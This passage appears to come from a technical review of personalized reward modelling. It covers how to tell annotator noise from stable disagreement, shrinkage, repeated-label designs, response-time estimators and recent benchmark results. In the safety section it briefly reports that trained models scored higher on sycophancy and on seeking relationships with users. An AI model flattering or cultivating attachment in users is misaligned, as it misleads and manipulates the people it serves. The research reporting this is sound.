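- With disagreement only, everyone always chooses the response they prefer, and the player wins every time.

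In the mixed population, a model with 76% accuracy gives every person the response they prefer. In the remaining 24% of cases, people choose against their own preference. Researchers should therefore compare a personalized model's accuracy with the highest achievable accuracy, which may be far below 100%.

Stable differences between people raise the ceiling on agreement only if some people prefer A and others prefer B. If half the population chose A 65% of the time and the other half chose it 55% of the time, A would still be the best response for everyone and the ceiling would stay at 60%. Even when preferences do differ in direction, modest differences raise the ceiling only a little. If the spread of preferences across people is a quarter of the spread of the noise in individual choices, 15% of people prefer B, but perfect personalization raises agreement only from 60% to 61.5%.

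### Learning one person's preference from a few labels

A developer has to estimate each person's leaning from their past choices. The simplest rule gives each person the response they chose last time. The table shows how often each rule matches a new label from the same person on the same pair.

| Rule | Noise only | Noise and disagreement equal | Disagreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
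| Give what the person chose once before | 52% | 68% | 100% |
| Give what the person truly prefers | 60% | 76% | 100% |

In the noise-only population, following one earlier choice is worse than ignoring the person, because it treats a chance answer as a preference. Following the majority of five earlier choices, at about 54%, is still worse than ignoring the person. Barreto and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that when users agree with each other, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and generally needs more data to do equally well.

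Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling each person's estimate towards the population average. Suppose a developer could measure a person's utility gap directly n times, each time with an independent error of standard deviation s. The average measurement x̄ then has an error variance of s²/n. The person's true gap differs from the population mean μ with variance τ². A compromise between the two is

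estimate = w x̄ + (1 − w) μ,

and its expected squared error is

w² s²/n + (1 − w)² τ².

Setting the slope in w to zero gives w s²/n = (1 − w) τ², so the best weight on the person's own data is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n).

If people do not differ, τ is 0 and the weight is 0 however many measurements there are. If the population spread is 1 and the noise spread is 2, relying only on a single measurement gives an expected squared error of 4, while assuming that everyone is average gives an error of 1. The best weight for a single measurement is 0.2, which lowers the error to 0.8. With 16 measurements, the best weight rises to 0.8 and the error falls to 0.2.

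*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied this weight to PRISM, whose participants rated responses on a scale of up to 100 points. For each of 1,394 participants, Raj fitted a line that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating. The typical error was 25.5 points with one shared line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines, and 23.3 with lines shrunk using the weight. Shrinkage improved on separate lines by more when data was scarce. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line, while shrunk lines beat it with five or more. With about three ratings, shrunk lines did worse than the shared line.

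Shrinkage helped about 72% of participants and hurt 28%. It pulls people towards the average both when their views are truly unusual and when they only look unusual because they gave few ratings. It pulls people with few ratings hardest, and Raj warns that they may come disproportionately from under-represented groups.

The personal lines also didn't change which response the model predicted people would prefer, so its accuracy stayed at 68.3%. A line with a positive slope raises or stretches a person's ratings but never reorders the responses. Most of the improvement came from learning how generously each person rates, which helps little in deciding whether that person should get A or B.

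### What binary labels add to the problem

Preference labels record only which response won, so the weight above is too optimistic for them. A direct measurement is equally informative at any gap, but a label becomes less informative as the gap grows. By the usual statistical measure, a label from an indifferent person carries 64% (2/π) as much information about the gap as a direct measurement. At a gap of 2s, it carries only 13%, because the person nearly always chooses the same response. If a person chooses A five times out of five, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit without shrinkage would estimate their gap as infinite.

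Raj tested a formula that uses the same weight to forecast the benefit of shrinkage. On four ratings datasets, the forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual benefit. On MultiPref, whose labels are ordered categories, the formula predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%.

Some learning methods also misestimate the strength of preferences from binary labels. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a simplified one-layer transformer that uses a person's earlier choices to predict the next one without retraining. It averages the choices, coded as +1 and −1, and applies one fixed linear conversion. With a choice precision of 1, a utility gap of 1 gives an average of 0.46 and a gap of 4 gives 0.96, so a conversion that is correct for the smaller gap would estimate the larger one at about 2.1. Sun and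 colleagues proved that such errors remain for some new people even with unlimited labels, and proposed adding response times. Their proof covers this simplified learner, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to one person's labels would not have the same flaw.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, asked how the benefit of personalization depends on the data. They described each dataset with four measures:

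- Disagreement between people is the share of pairs on which any user differs from the others, with a stricter count of pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority.
- Consistency within a person is how stable someone's preferences remain over time and across similar situations.
- The presence of minority users depends on how often each user agrees with the majority vote. A user who agrees less than half the time counts as a minority user.
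- Room for personalization is the gap between the accuracy of a shared reward model and the consistency of individual users.

Of the three datasets, only TL;DR contains choices by people. It uses the summary comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, limited to the five most active annotators. In P-SOUPS, a language model simulates users with opposing preferences for expertise, level of detail and style. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models simulate eight users.

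| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Simulated | Human | Simulated |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs with at least 30% opposing the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Users' agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Consistency | 1 | ? | 1 |

The last row matters most for interpreting the results. The simulated users have a consistency of 1 by construction, so all their disagreement is stable. The entry for the human annotators is a question mark because their dataset has no repeated labels, which are needed to measure consistency, so the room for personalization is unknown on the only human dataset.

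Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, by analogy with reliability scores for surveys, but those scores don't measure how often someone repeats an answer. Even that rate would not be quite the right upper limit on a model's accuracy. For example, someone who picks A six times in ten repeats their answer only 52% of the time, but a model that always predicts A is right 60% of the time.

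The eight methods include two that do not personalize. The table gives their accuracy with the most training data.

| Method | How it treats users | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained reward model | No further training | 51% | 65% | 62% |
| Vanilla reward model | One model trained on merged labels | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model three of the user's similar past choices | 48% | 49% | 51% |
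| Conditional reward model | Adds a user ID to the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| Individual reward models | Trains a separate model for each user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Variational preference learning | Compresses a user's choices into a code | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| Group preference optimization | Trains a module to predict from a few examples | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| Personalized reward model | Learns user codes together with shared preferences | 86% | 68% | 88% |

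The best method beat the vanilla model by 37 percentage points on P-SOUPS and 14 on Personal-LLM, but by only 4 on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to low disagreement among annotators, but noise may also have contributed. With 1,000 training examples from TL;DR, individual models reached 56%, below the vanilla model's 59%, as expected if they were fitting chance answers. With the same number of examples from P-SOUPS, where the simulated users always choose consistently, individual models reached 74%.

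Personalization helped the one minority user in Personal-LLM. The vanilla model predicted that user's choices 35% of the time, compared with 71% for an individual model. The personalized reward model, which was best on average, was right 57% of the time.

For new users of Personal-LLM, group preference optimization reached 83% accuracy with 30 labelled pairs. This was close to the 85% reached by individual models trained on the full data. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73%.

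Dong and colleagues also report that personalization can lower scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. They used RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response. Training individual models on P-SOUPS lowered accuracy from 92% to 82% on safety and from 84% to 77% on reasoning. However, the vanilla model trained on the same data fell further, to 70% and 58%, and it also lost more on Personal-LLM. The losses therefore seem to come from training on these preferences, with or without personalization, and personalization may even have reduced them.

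### Results with real people

Early results on PRISM looked much better than those on TL;DR. *LoRe* (2025) expresses each person's reward as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions. It reported 71% accuracy on PRISM with about four examples per person, compared with 62.5% for one model shared by everyone. The gain held for people whose labels it had not used in training.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found an error in the code released with *LoRe*. The code formatted chosen responses as ordinary text but rejected ones as a code list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. In the paper's replication, fixing this cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the starting reward model. Correspondence with the *LoRe* team indicated that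 the same error had affected the published figures.

Eldagla and colleagues then built a model that adds a personal term to a shared reward. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on Community Alignment, the five-country dataset released by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. The 200 people sampled had labelled a median of 225 pairs each, and the terms did not improve accuracy even for those with at least 250. There was no reliable gain on PRISM either. For 60 new people, the model's accuracy was 65.4% after adapting to five of each person's choices and 66.1% after 50, compared with 66.6% for the shared reward alone.

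Other methods do slightly better. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested five personalized reward models on people who were not in the PRISM training data. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, their accuracies ranged from 51.7% to 58.5%, compared with 57.1% for an unpersonalized reward model. The paper's own method was the most accurate. It beat the unpersonalized model by 3.7 points with a smaller language model, but by only 1.4 points with the 8-billion-parameter one, which is less than the margin of error.

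Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *PRISM-X*, where the original PRISM participants judged the models themselves. They trained one model on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences and another that also learned a code for each person. Two years after giving those preferences, 530 participants blindly compared these two models with an untuned model and a model whose prompt described the participant.

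| Model | How often participants chose its first response |
|---|---|
| Trained with personal codes | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% |
| Untuned | 22.0% |
| Prompted with a personal description | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from pooled human feedback. When participants chose one of the two trained models, they chose the personalized one about 53% of the time, an advantage of borderline statistical significance. The two models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after a full conversation, but the personalized model scored 1.5 points higher on a 100-point rating scale.

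### Why the gains are small

Weak methods, little disagreement and a low noise ceiling could each produce these results. Weak methods are clearly part of the cause on some tests. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), an oracle gets nearly every answer right, so noise cannot explain why the best frontier model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. On TL;DR, the annotators agreed with the majority vote 81–87% of the time, but the vanilla model predicted only 64% of their choices. Each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the first figure, but much of the model's error probably comes from failing to predict shared preferences.

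To check whether their method could detect personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences for two groups in the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find strong, consistent differences with that much data per person. It could still miss weaker differences or ones tied to particular topics. For example, a person's choices between recipes may not reveal that they want religious comfort after a loss. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that all three methods they compared did worse on conversations unlike a person's earlier ones.

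Noise in people's choices lowers the ceiling on prediction accuracy, but these studies did not measure by how much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. If these had been simple two-way choices, even a perfect predictor would be right only 68–80% of the time, depending on how the inconsistency was spread across pairs. The ceiling also depends on which pairs are tested. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a PRISM test set that leaves out pairs with a quality difference below 10%, which probably raises the ceiling by removing many of the pairs on which people choose inconsistently.

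A lack of data is unlikely to explain the result on Community Alignment, where the median person supplied 225 labels. Either the people there differ little in general tastes, or they differ in ways the model cannot represent. The PRISM results are harder to interpret because each person supplied far fewer labels.

### Safety, facts and unknown users

One objection is that giving people what they prefer may harm them. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score conversations on ten-point scales. The two trained models scored 0.5 points higher than the others on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and 0.6 points higher on seeking a relationship with the user. Pooled training had these effects too, so refusing to personalize would not remove them. Personalization also has its own risks. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues warn that a learned profile could encode someone's political beliefs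 or health and help others manipulate them. A common reply is to personalize within limits that apply to everyone. Zhang, Milli and colleagues do not recommend steering models towards "any and all preferences", and treat learning diverse preferences as an intermediate step.

Personalization can also be wrong when a question has a correct answer. If the same 40% of annotators always chose the dangerous painkiller dose, a personalized model could predict every label perfectly while giving those people the wrong dose every time. A developer can keep the facts the same for everyone and personalize only things like tone and length. Labels can show that a preference is stable, but not whether it is a matter of taste.

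Most users of a chatbot never labelled its training data. Under shrinkage, these users start with the response that suits the population, because the weight on their own data is zero until they provide labels. The personalized model in *PRISM-X* has a generic code for such users. To adapt to new people later, a model needs training data from many different annotators. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the error for new users that keeps falling as the number of annotators grows, but levels off if the extra labels all come from the same annotators.

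A developer can also ask users what they want. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to methods that use their explicit judgements or stated preferences, and 52.5 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.

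## How repeated labels separate noise from disagreement

When each person labels a pair only once, a 60–40 split could come from choice noise or stable disagreement. Having the same people label the pair again can show which, because people with firm preferences repeat their answers, while people who waver often change them.

### Self-agreement and cross-agreement

Suppose that each person answers the comparison twice and that the two answers are independent, given their personal choice probability p_i. Write m for the average of p_i, which is 0.6 here. Four steps connect self-agreement with cross-agreement:

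1. Person i picks A twice with probability p_i² and B twice with probability (1 − p_i)². The chance of the same answer twice is therefore 1 − 2p_i + 2p_i².
2. Averaging over people gives self-agreement = 1 − 2m + 2 × (average of p_i²).
3. Two different people drawn at random each pick A with probability m, so cross-agreement = 1 − 2m + 2m².
4. Subtracting leaves 2 × (average of p_i² − m²). The expression in brackets is the variance of p_i, so

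self-agreement − cross-agreement = 2 Var(p_i).

Repeated labels distinguish the three populations that all produced a 60–40 split. If everyone has the same choice probability, a person's second label is as likely to match their first as a stranger's label would be.

| Population | Var(p_i) | Cross-agreement | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0 | 52% | 52% |
| Noise and disagreement equal | 0.079 | 52% | 68% |
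| Disagreement only | 0.24 | 52% | 100% |

Strangers disagree 48% of the time here. Dividing the difference between the two agreement rates by that 48% gives the share of the variance in labels that comes from differences between people. In the mixed population, that share is 16/48, or a third. The share is a half for the perceived gaps themselves, since the population spread equals the noise spread, but it is smaller for labels because a label keeps only the sign of the gap. Two perceived gaps from the same person therefore have a correlation of 0.5 in this population, while two labels have a correlation of only 0.33.

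A positive difference does not prove that anyone prefers B. In the earlier example of an interface that forces a choice, 20% of people firmly prefer A and the other 80% pick at random. Self-agreement is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, well above 52%. If nobody leans towards B, self-agreement in a 60–40 split cannot exceed 60%, so a true rate above 60% means that some people choose B more often than A.

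Developers rarely have many repeated labels for one pair, but they can average both rates over many pairs because the result holds for each pair separately. They must then calculate cross-agreement from different people's labels on the same pair. If they calculated it from the overall share of labels favoring the left response, they would get about 50%, and every pair with an obvious winner would look like evidence of disagreement.

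### From choice probabilities to rewards

Shirali and colleagues use the same variance in Lemma 5.3, which gets around their proof that anonymous labels cannot reveal how much people's reward differences vary. They train a model on two labels at a time from the same person. Given the same comparison in both places, the model estimates two quantities:

- J₁ is the chance that a person picks A both times, which is the average of p_i².
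- J₂ is the chance that a person picks A the first time and B the second, which is the average of p_i(1 − p_i).

Their sum is the chance of picking A the first time, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of p_i. In the mixed population, J₁ is about 0.44 and J₂ about 0.16, which gives 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08. The lemma then converts this into a variance of reward differences:

V = [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(Δ̄)².

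Here Δ̄ is the average reward difference and σ′(Δ̄) is the slope of the logistic curve at that point. Where the curve is flat, the formula divides by a small number, so a small variation in choice probabilities implies a large variation in rewards.

The conversion treats the curve as a straight line around Δ̄, which works only if people's reward differences are close together. In the earlier population, where half the people choose A 90% of the time and half choose it 30% of the time, the variance of p_i is 0.09 and the formula gives V = 1.80, but the true value is 2.32. For two groups with reward differences of 6 and −6, split 60–40, the formula gives 7.5, but the true value is 34.6.

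Even an underestimate of V can be useful. Shirali and colleagues put it into direct preference optimization by changing the predicted share of labels for A from σ(Δ̄) to

σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) V,

where σ″ measures how the curve bends. In the 90%–30% population, the true average reward difference is 0.675. The usual formula would predict a 66.3% share for A at that value, so training settles on a smaller difference to fit the observed 60%. The corrected formula predicts 59.7%, which lets training settle close to the true average. (Δ̄ is unknown in advance, so the method takes it from the language model as training proceeds.)

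Shirali and colleagues tried this in a simulation with three equally common types of people. Ordinary training favoured a compromise response, while corrected training favoured the responses with the highest average utility. The two labels in their method can come from different comparisons, and the model must then extrapolate to a repeated comparison. Asking the same question twice measures J₁ and J₂ directly.

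### The true-and-error model

Working out how many people prefer A requires an assumption about how errors arise, because the variance of p_i alone does not determine that number. Psychologists who study gambles often assume the constant error rate described earlier. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, assumes that each person truly prefers one option during a session and reverses each answer with the same probability e, which is below one half.

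Let f be the share of people who truly prefer A. Then

- P(A twice) = f(1 − e)² + (1 − f)e²
- P(B twice) = (1 − f)(1 − e)² + fe²
- P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e).

The share f does not appear in the last line, so we can calculate the error rate from the switching rate alone. If self-agreement is 68%, people switch answers 32% of the time, so e(1 − e) = 0.16 and e = 20%. The share of labels for A is f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e. If that share is 0.6, then 0.2 + 0.6f = 0.6, so about 67% of people truly prefer A.

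In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum (2013) works through a case with the same 60% share but fewer errors. The error rate is 11%, and 63% of people truly prefer the more popular option. Overall, 50% of people choose it both times, compared with 36% if their two answers were independent.

Earlier versions of the model assumed one error rate for every question. Repeated labels let researchers estimate a separate rate for each question. This matters for preference labels because annotators probably make more mistakes when comparing two long technical answers than when comparing two greetings.

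Thurstone's model fits just as well the 68% of people who give the same answer twice, if the gaps a person perceives between A and B on the two occasions have a correlation of about 0.5. It estimates that 64% of people prefer A, close to the true-and-error model's 67%. But it attributes most of the switching to people who are nearly indifferent, whereas the true-and-error model assumes everyone is equally likely to make an error. A developer who accepts Thurstone's model would therefore ask the switchers again.

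Two answers per person do little to distinguish the models. The true-and-error model has two unknowns, and the four possible patterns (AA, AB, BA and BB) give three independent numbers, which leaves one testable prediction, that as many people switch from A to B as from B to A. Thurstone's model makes the same prediction, as does any other model in which the two occasions are alike. A failed test would show that something changed between the occasions, such as the annotators' understanding of the task.

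### Why two answers are not enough

Market researchers use repeated taste tests to find out whether a close result comes from opposed tastes or from people who cannot tell two products apart. Mark Moody, of Burke Marketing Research, gives an example in which 250 people taste two kinds of oatmeal twice. Kind A gets 55% of the choices, and 80 people (32%) switch their choice between tests. Moody assumes that the switchers cannot tell the products apart and that an equal number of people who also cannot gave the same answer twice by chance, so 160 people are guessing. Of the other 90, 57 prefer A and 33 prefer B.

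If we apply the same method to our 60–40 split, also with 32% switching, we estimate that 64% of people pick at random, 28% firmly prefer A and only 8% firmly prefer B. Both models fit the data perfectly, but the true-and-error model put the share who prefer B at 33%.

Most people can even prefer the option that gets fewer labels. Suppose people who prefer A never make errors, while those who prefer B choose A by mistake 40% of the time, perhaps because B's advantage is hard to notice. If 33% of people prefer A and 67% prefer B, A still gets 60% of the labels, and people still switch 32% of the time.

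Each row of the table below fits the two-answer data. The last two columns give predictions for people who answer three or four times.

| Explanation | Prefer A | Prefer B | Pick at random | Best accuracy of a personalized model | Three answers, all A | Four answers, two of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone's model | 64% | 36% | 0% | 76% | 35% | 19% |
| One error rate for everyone | 67% | 33% | 0% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
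| Errors only among people who prefer B | 33% | 67% | 0% | 73% | 38% | 23% |
| Firm or guessing | 28% | 8% | 64% | 68% | 36% | 24% |

A third answer from each person adds little information. The chance that a person gives three identical answers is 1 − 3p_i(1 − p_i), and two answers per person already determine the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is 0.16. The share of people who give the same answer three times is therefore 52% in every row. The only new information is how that 52% divides between AAA and BBB, and the predictions for AAA differ by at most 4 percentage points.

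Four answers per person start to distinguish the explanations, because people who guess split two and two far more often than people who err 20% of the time. In a sample of 200 people, the standard error of the share who split two and two is about 3 points, which is enough to tell 15% from 24% but not from 19%. Telling Thurstone's model from a single error rate would take around 1,000 people.

Collecting more answers per person also makes it possible to estimate more unknowns. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people judge each choice four times and fitted two error rates per choice. Two answers per person would be too few to estimate both rates, because there would be three unknowns (the two rates and the share of people who prefer A) and only two observed quantities (the share of labels for A and the rate of switching).

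### The beta-binomial model

When people answer many times, the natural thing to study is how often each of them picked A. The beta-binomial model describes these counts, and researchers use it for repeated taste tests. It assumes that p_i varies across people along a smooth curve, the beta distribution. Two numbers fix the curve: the average m and the correlation ρ between two answers from the same person. The variance of p_i is then

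Var(p_i) = ρ m(1 − m).

If ρ is 0, everyone has the same choice probability, so a close result means that everyone is nearly indifferent. If ρ is 1, each person always makes the same choice, so a close result means that two groups have opposite tastes. With two answers per person, ρ is the share of variance worked out earlier, which is a third when self-agreement is 68%.

Suppose each person compares A and B ten times and A gets 60% of the choices overall. People choose A six times on average in all three populations, but the standard deviation of their counts is 1.5 if ρ is 0, 3.1 if ρ is a third and 4.9 if ρ is 1. Statisticians call the spread beyond 1.5 overdispersion.

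The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), where a = m(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − m)(1 − ρ)/ρ. If a and b are both above 1, most people are somewhere in the middle. If both are below 1, people pile up at the two ends. To fit the model to N people, of whom person j picks A x_j times out of n_j, RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical software R, gives the log-likelihood

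−N log Beta(a, b) + Σ log Beta(a + x_j, b + n_j − x_j),

where Beta is a standard mathematical function. The number of answers can differ from person to person, which is convenient when some annotators leave early. Comparing the fit with that of a model in which ρ is 0 tests whether people differ at all. Because ρ cannot be negative in this model, the usual p-values are probably a little too large, so the test errs towards finding no disagreement.

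The smooth curve can misstate how many people prefer B, though. Fitted to the 60–40 split with 68% self-agreement, it implies that 36% do, almost exactly as in Thurstone's model. It would imply the same if the truth were Moody's mixture, in which 64% guess and 8% prefer B, because two answers per person aren't enough to distinguish the populations. Collecting more answers per person can show that the curve fits badly. So can adding a "no preference" button, which people who would otherwise guess can choose instead. In *A Bayesian Approach to Analyzing Replicated Preference Tests*, Dubnicka (2013) provides methods for both approaches and notes that most existing methods assess only the overall preference for a product, sometimes with a measure of overdispersion.

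Moody recommends discarding the switchers before testing which product wins. This helps to find a winner, but it would ruin a measurement of disagreement. In the noise-only population, 36% of people pick A twice and 16% pick B twice. Without the switchers, the labels split 69–31 and everyone left looks perfectly consistent, even though the 31% who chose B all lean towards A.

### Designing the repeats

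A developer could add repeats to ordinary annotation work as follows:

1. Draw the pairs and the annotators at random, so that the agreement rates apply to the whole dataset and not just to its hardest pairs or most diligent workers.
2. Show each chosen pair twice in one session, with many other comparisons in between, and twice more in a session one or two weeks later.
3. Do not announce the repeats. In the gambling experiments described earlier, many people varied their answers on purpose when they knew a question would come up again.
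4. Swap the left and right responses on a random half of the repeats.
5. Keep the instructions, the screen and the pay the same throughout.

Birnbaum's experiments follow much of this pattern. Each block of trials presents the same choice twice, with other choices in between, and a person may have to press opposite buttons to pick the same option both times.

The delay before asking people to label the same item again is a compromise, because a short delay lets them answer from memory and a long one gives them time to change their minds. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a study of how consistently people label texts, used a two-week delay. It cites one earlier experiment in which consistency fell steadily as the delay increased from one week to one month, and another in which it fell as the delay increased from a few minutes to a few days. These results alone don't show whether people forgot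 their earlier answers or changed their opinions.

Repeats both within and between sessions help to separate the two. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, attribute a switch within a short session to random error but allow people's true preferences to change from one session to the next. Suppose that people agree with themselves 76% of the time within a session and 68% of the time between sessions, and with strangers 52% of the time. The 48% disagreement between strangers then divides into three parts:

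- 24 points (100 − 76) come from noise within a session.
- 8 points (76 − 68) come from changes between sessions.
- 16 points (68 − 52) come from differences between people that last from one session to the next.

If the mix of opinions in the population stays the same, the 8 points equal the average squared change in a person's choice probability. A typical change is then √0.08, or about 28 percentage points.

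Changes between sessions may be passing moods or lasting changes of mind, and a third session can help distinguish them. Moods that vary independently from day to day produce as many switches between the first and third sessions as between the first and second, while drifting opinions produce more switches over the longer gap. Drift seems to be common in choices between gambles. In *Testing Transitivity*, 21 of 22 participants switched more often as the gap between sessions grew, and the trend was statistically significant for 15 of them.

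Birnbaum describes an extreme hypothetical case in which one person answers the same question twice in each of 20 sessions, always picking one option in the first eight sessions and the other in the last twelve. The answers split 60–40, but the two answers within each session always match, so the split comes entirely from one change of mind. A developer would do best to follow the person's current preference, which can't be read from the 60–40 total.

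### How many people to ask

If 200 people answer twice and the true self-agreement is 68%, the standard error is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 200) ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

The gap between 68% and the 52% expected from noise alone is almost five times the standard error, so 200 people are enough to detect disagreement of this size. Estimating cross-agreement from the same answers does not noticeably change the margin. The error rate is still fairly uncertain. An observed 68% has a 95% confidence interval of about 61.5% to 74.5%, which corresponds to error rates from 15% to 26% in the true-and-error model with the share for A held at 60%.

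Weak disagreement is much harder to detect. If the population spread is a quarter of the noise spread, self-agreement is 53.8%, less than two points above cross-agreement. For that difference to be twice its standard error, about 3,200 people would have to answer the pair twice. A developer can reach similar precision with fewer people by pooling pairs, for example by having 200 people repeat 20 pairs each. One person's answers on different pairs may be related, so these 4,000 repeats provide somewhat less information than 4,000 from different people.

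When each pair has only a few annotators, counting matches between different people is the safest way to estimate cross-agreement. Summing the squares of the observed label shares would also count each label's match with itself, which overstates how often two different people agree.

### When the estimates go wrong

Noise looks like disagreement when annotators remember their first answers and repeat them. If a third of the noise-only population did this, self-agreement would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 52% = 68%, the same as in the population where noise and disagreement are equal. A developer might then build a personalized model for people who all want the same response. The risk is highest for memorable pairs, such as those with a joke or a shocking answer.

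Dropout can also inflate self-agreement. Of the 30 annotators who began the first task in *Consistency is Key*, only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. If the annotators who return are more careful than those who leave, their self-agreement will overstate the consistency of the original group.

A habit of favoring one position can bias self-agreement up or down. Suppose 10% of the noise-only population always click the response on the left. If the responses stay in place on the repeat, these people look perfectly consistent, and overall self-agreement rises from 52% to about 57%. If the responses always swap places, these people change their choice every time, and overall self-agreement falls to about 47%. Swapping on a random half of the repeats makes them look like people who guess, which is appropriate because their choices don't depend on which response is A and which is B. Comparing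 self-agreement on the swapped and unswapped repeats also shows how common the habit is.

People who recognise a repeat may also change their answer. Moody warns that a taster with no real preference might pick the other product the second time to be fair. This makes people look noisier than they are. If enough of them do it, self-agreement falls below cross-agreement, which cannot happen with independent answers because a variance is never negative. A clear shortfall therefore means that the repeats have failed to produce independent answers.

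Real changes of mind also look like noise. If everyone has a firm preference but 20% of people change theirs between the two answers, self-agreement is 80%. The true-and-error model would then estimate an error rate of 11%, even though no one made an error. New guidelines, news events or more experience with the task could cause such changes in preference.

Repeated labels cannot detect stable errors, such as the mistaken belief about the painkiller dose in the earlier example. Annotators who wrongly think the instructions ask for the shorter response would also repeat their choice every time.

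*Consistency is Key* proposed that the two agreement rates could show why annotators disagree. Low agreement between people but high consistency within each person would indicate a subjective question, and low values of both would indicate an ambiguous or difficult one. Two researchers then labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, without a fixed link to the agreement rates. Their labels did not explain the rates, but the researchers often disagreed with each other, so the test may have failed because the labels were unreliable. With only 16 annotators and 50 texts per task, the test could also have missed a modest relationship.

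A developer can check whether annotators misread the task by asking them to explain their choices, or by clarifying the instructions for a random half of them before they answer again. If people in that half switch from B to A much more often than the others, the original disagreement was at least partly about the task rather than the responses.

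## Evidence that does not need the same question twice

Repeating questions takes annotation time, and the results are misleading if annotators remember their first answers. Other kinds of evidence need only one answer per question from each annotator. Each kind helps explain a 60–40 split but needs an extra assumption.

| What the developer collects | What it can identify | Main extra assumption |
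|---|---|---|
| Response times | Average utility | Everyone is equally cautious |
| Each person's favourite of three responses | How tastes vary across answers | Utility is a weighted sum of known features |
| One person's labels on different pairs | Differences between people that show up on more than one pair | Tastes carry over between pairs |
| Whether each response passes two quality thresholds | The average and spread of its perceived quality | Everyone applies the same thresholds |
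| "No preference" answers | How often people have no preference | People who have none would guess evenly if forced to choose |
| Reasons for disagreement | Possible causes | The same reason would apply next time |

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility from one anonymous choice per person, which is impossible from the choices alone. They assume that people decide according to the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology:

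1. A person starts with no evidence either way and gathers it while comparing the responses.
2. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a rate equal to the person's utility gap g, with random fluctuations along the way.
3. The person picks A if the evidence reaches a boundary b, and B if it reaches −b. A more cautious person has a higher boundary.

The chance of picking A is then σ(2bg), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a choice precision of 2b. The average decision time is

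(b/g) × tanh(bg),

which is longest, at b², for someone who is indifferent. A large gap carries the evidence to a boundary quickly, while a small one leaves it wandering.

In the population described earlier, 68% of people have a gap of 2 in favour of A and 32% have a gap of 6 in favour of B. This produces the same 60–40 split as when everyone has a gap of 0.404 in favour of A. If everyone has a boundary of 0.5, the two populations differ in how long people take to choose. Where everyone has the small gap, people take about 99% as long as an indifferent person, whichever option they pick. In the 68–32 population, people who pick A take 76% as long as an indifferent person on average, and people who pick B take 42% as long.

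To estimate average utility from response times, Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each time. They count the weight as positive if the person chose A and negative if the person chose B, then average over everyone. With a boundary of 0.5, an answer that takes a quarter of an indifferent person's average time has a weight of 6.0. The weight falls to 2.0 at half that time, 0.31 at the full time and less than 0.01 at twice the time. The expected value of the weighted average is exactly the average utility gap, however the gaps vary across people. In the 68–32 population it is −0.56, so B correctly ranks ahead. If the model holds, a developer with enough data can therefore use response times to prevent a loss of average utility that would be unavoidable with choices alone.

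The average does not show whether preferences are stable, because people whose moods vary from day to day can produce the same choices and response times as two groups with fixed preferences.

### Unequal caution and reading time

The boundary is unknown in practice, so Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers, which are very unlikely if the boundary is high. This works only if everyone has the same boundary. Otherwise, the estimate approaches the boundary of the least cautious people.

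The resulting error can be large. Suppose half of people have a gap of 1 in favour of A and a boundary of 2, while the other half have a gap of 1 in favour of B and a boundary of 1, so the true average gap is zero. The method would use a boundary of 1 for everyone, attribute the cautious group's slow answers to weak preferences, and estimate their gap at about 0.14 instead of 1. The estimated average would then be −0.43, a clear but false advantage for B. The labels alone would be misleading in the other direction, with 55% for A. Using a separate boundary for each known group, such as the users of each annotation interface, would help if people within each group were similarly cautious.

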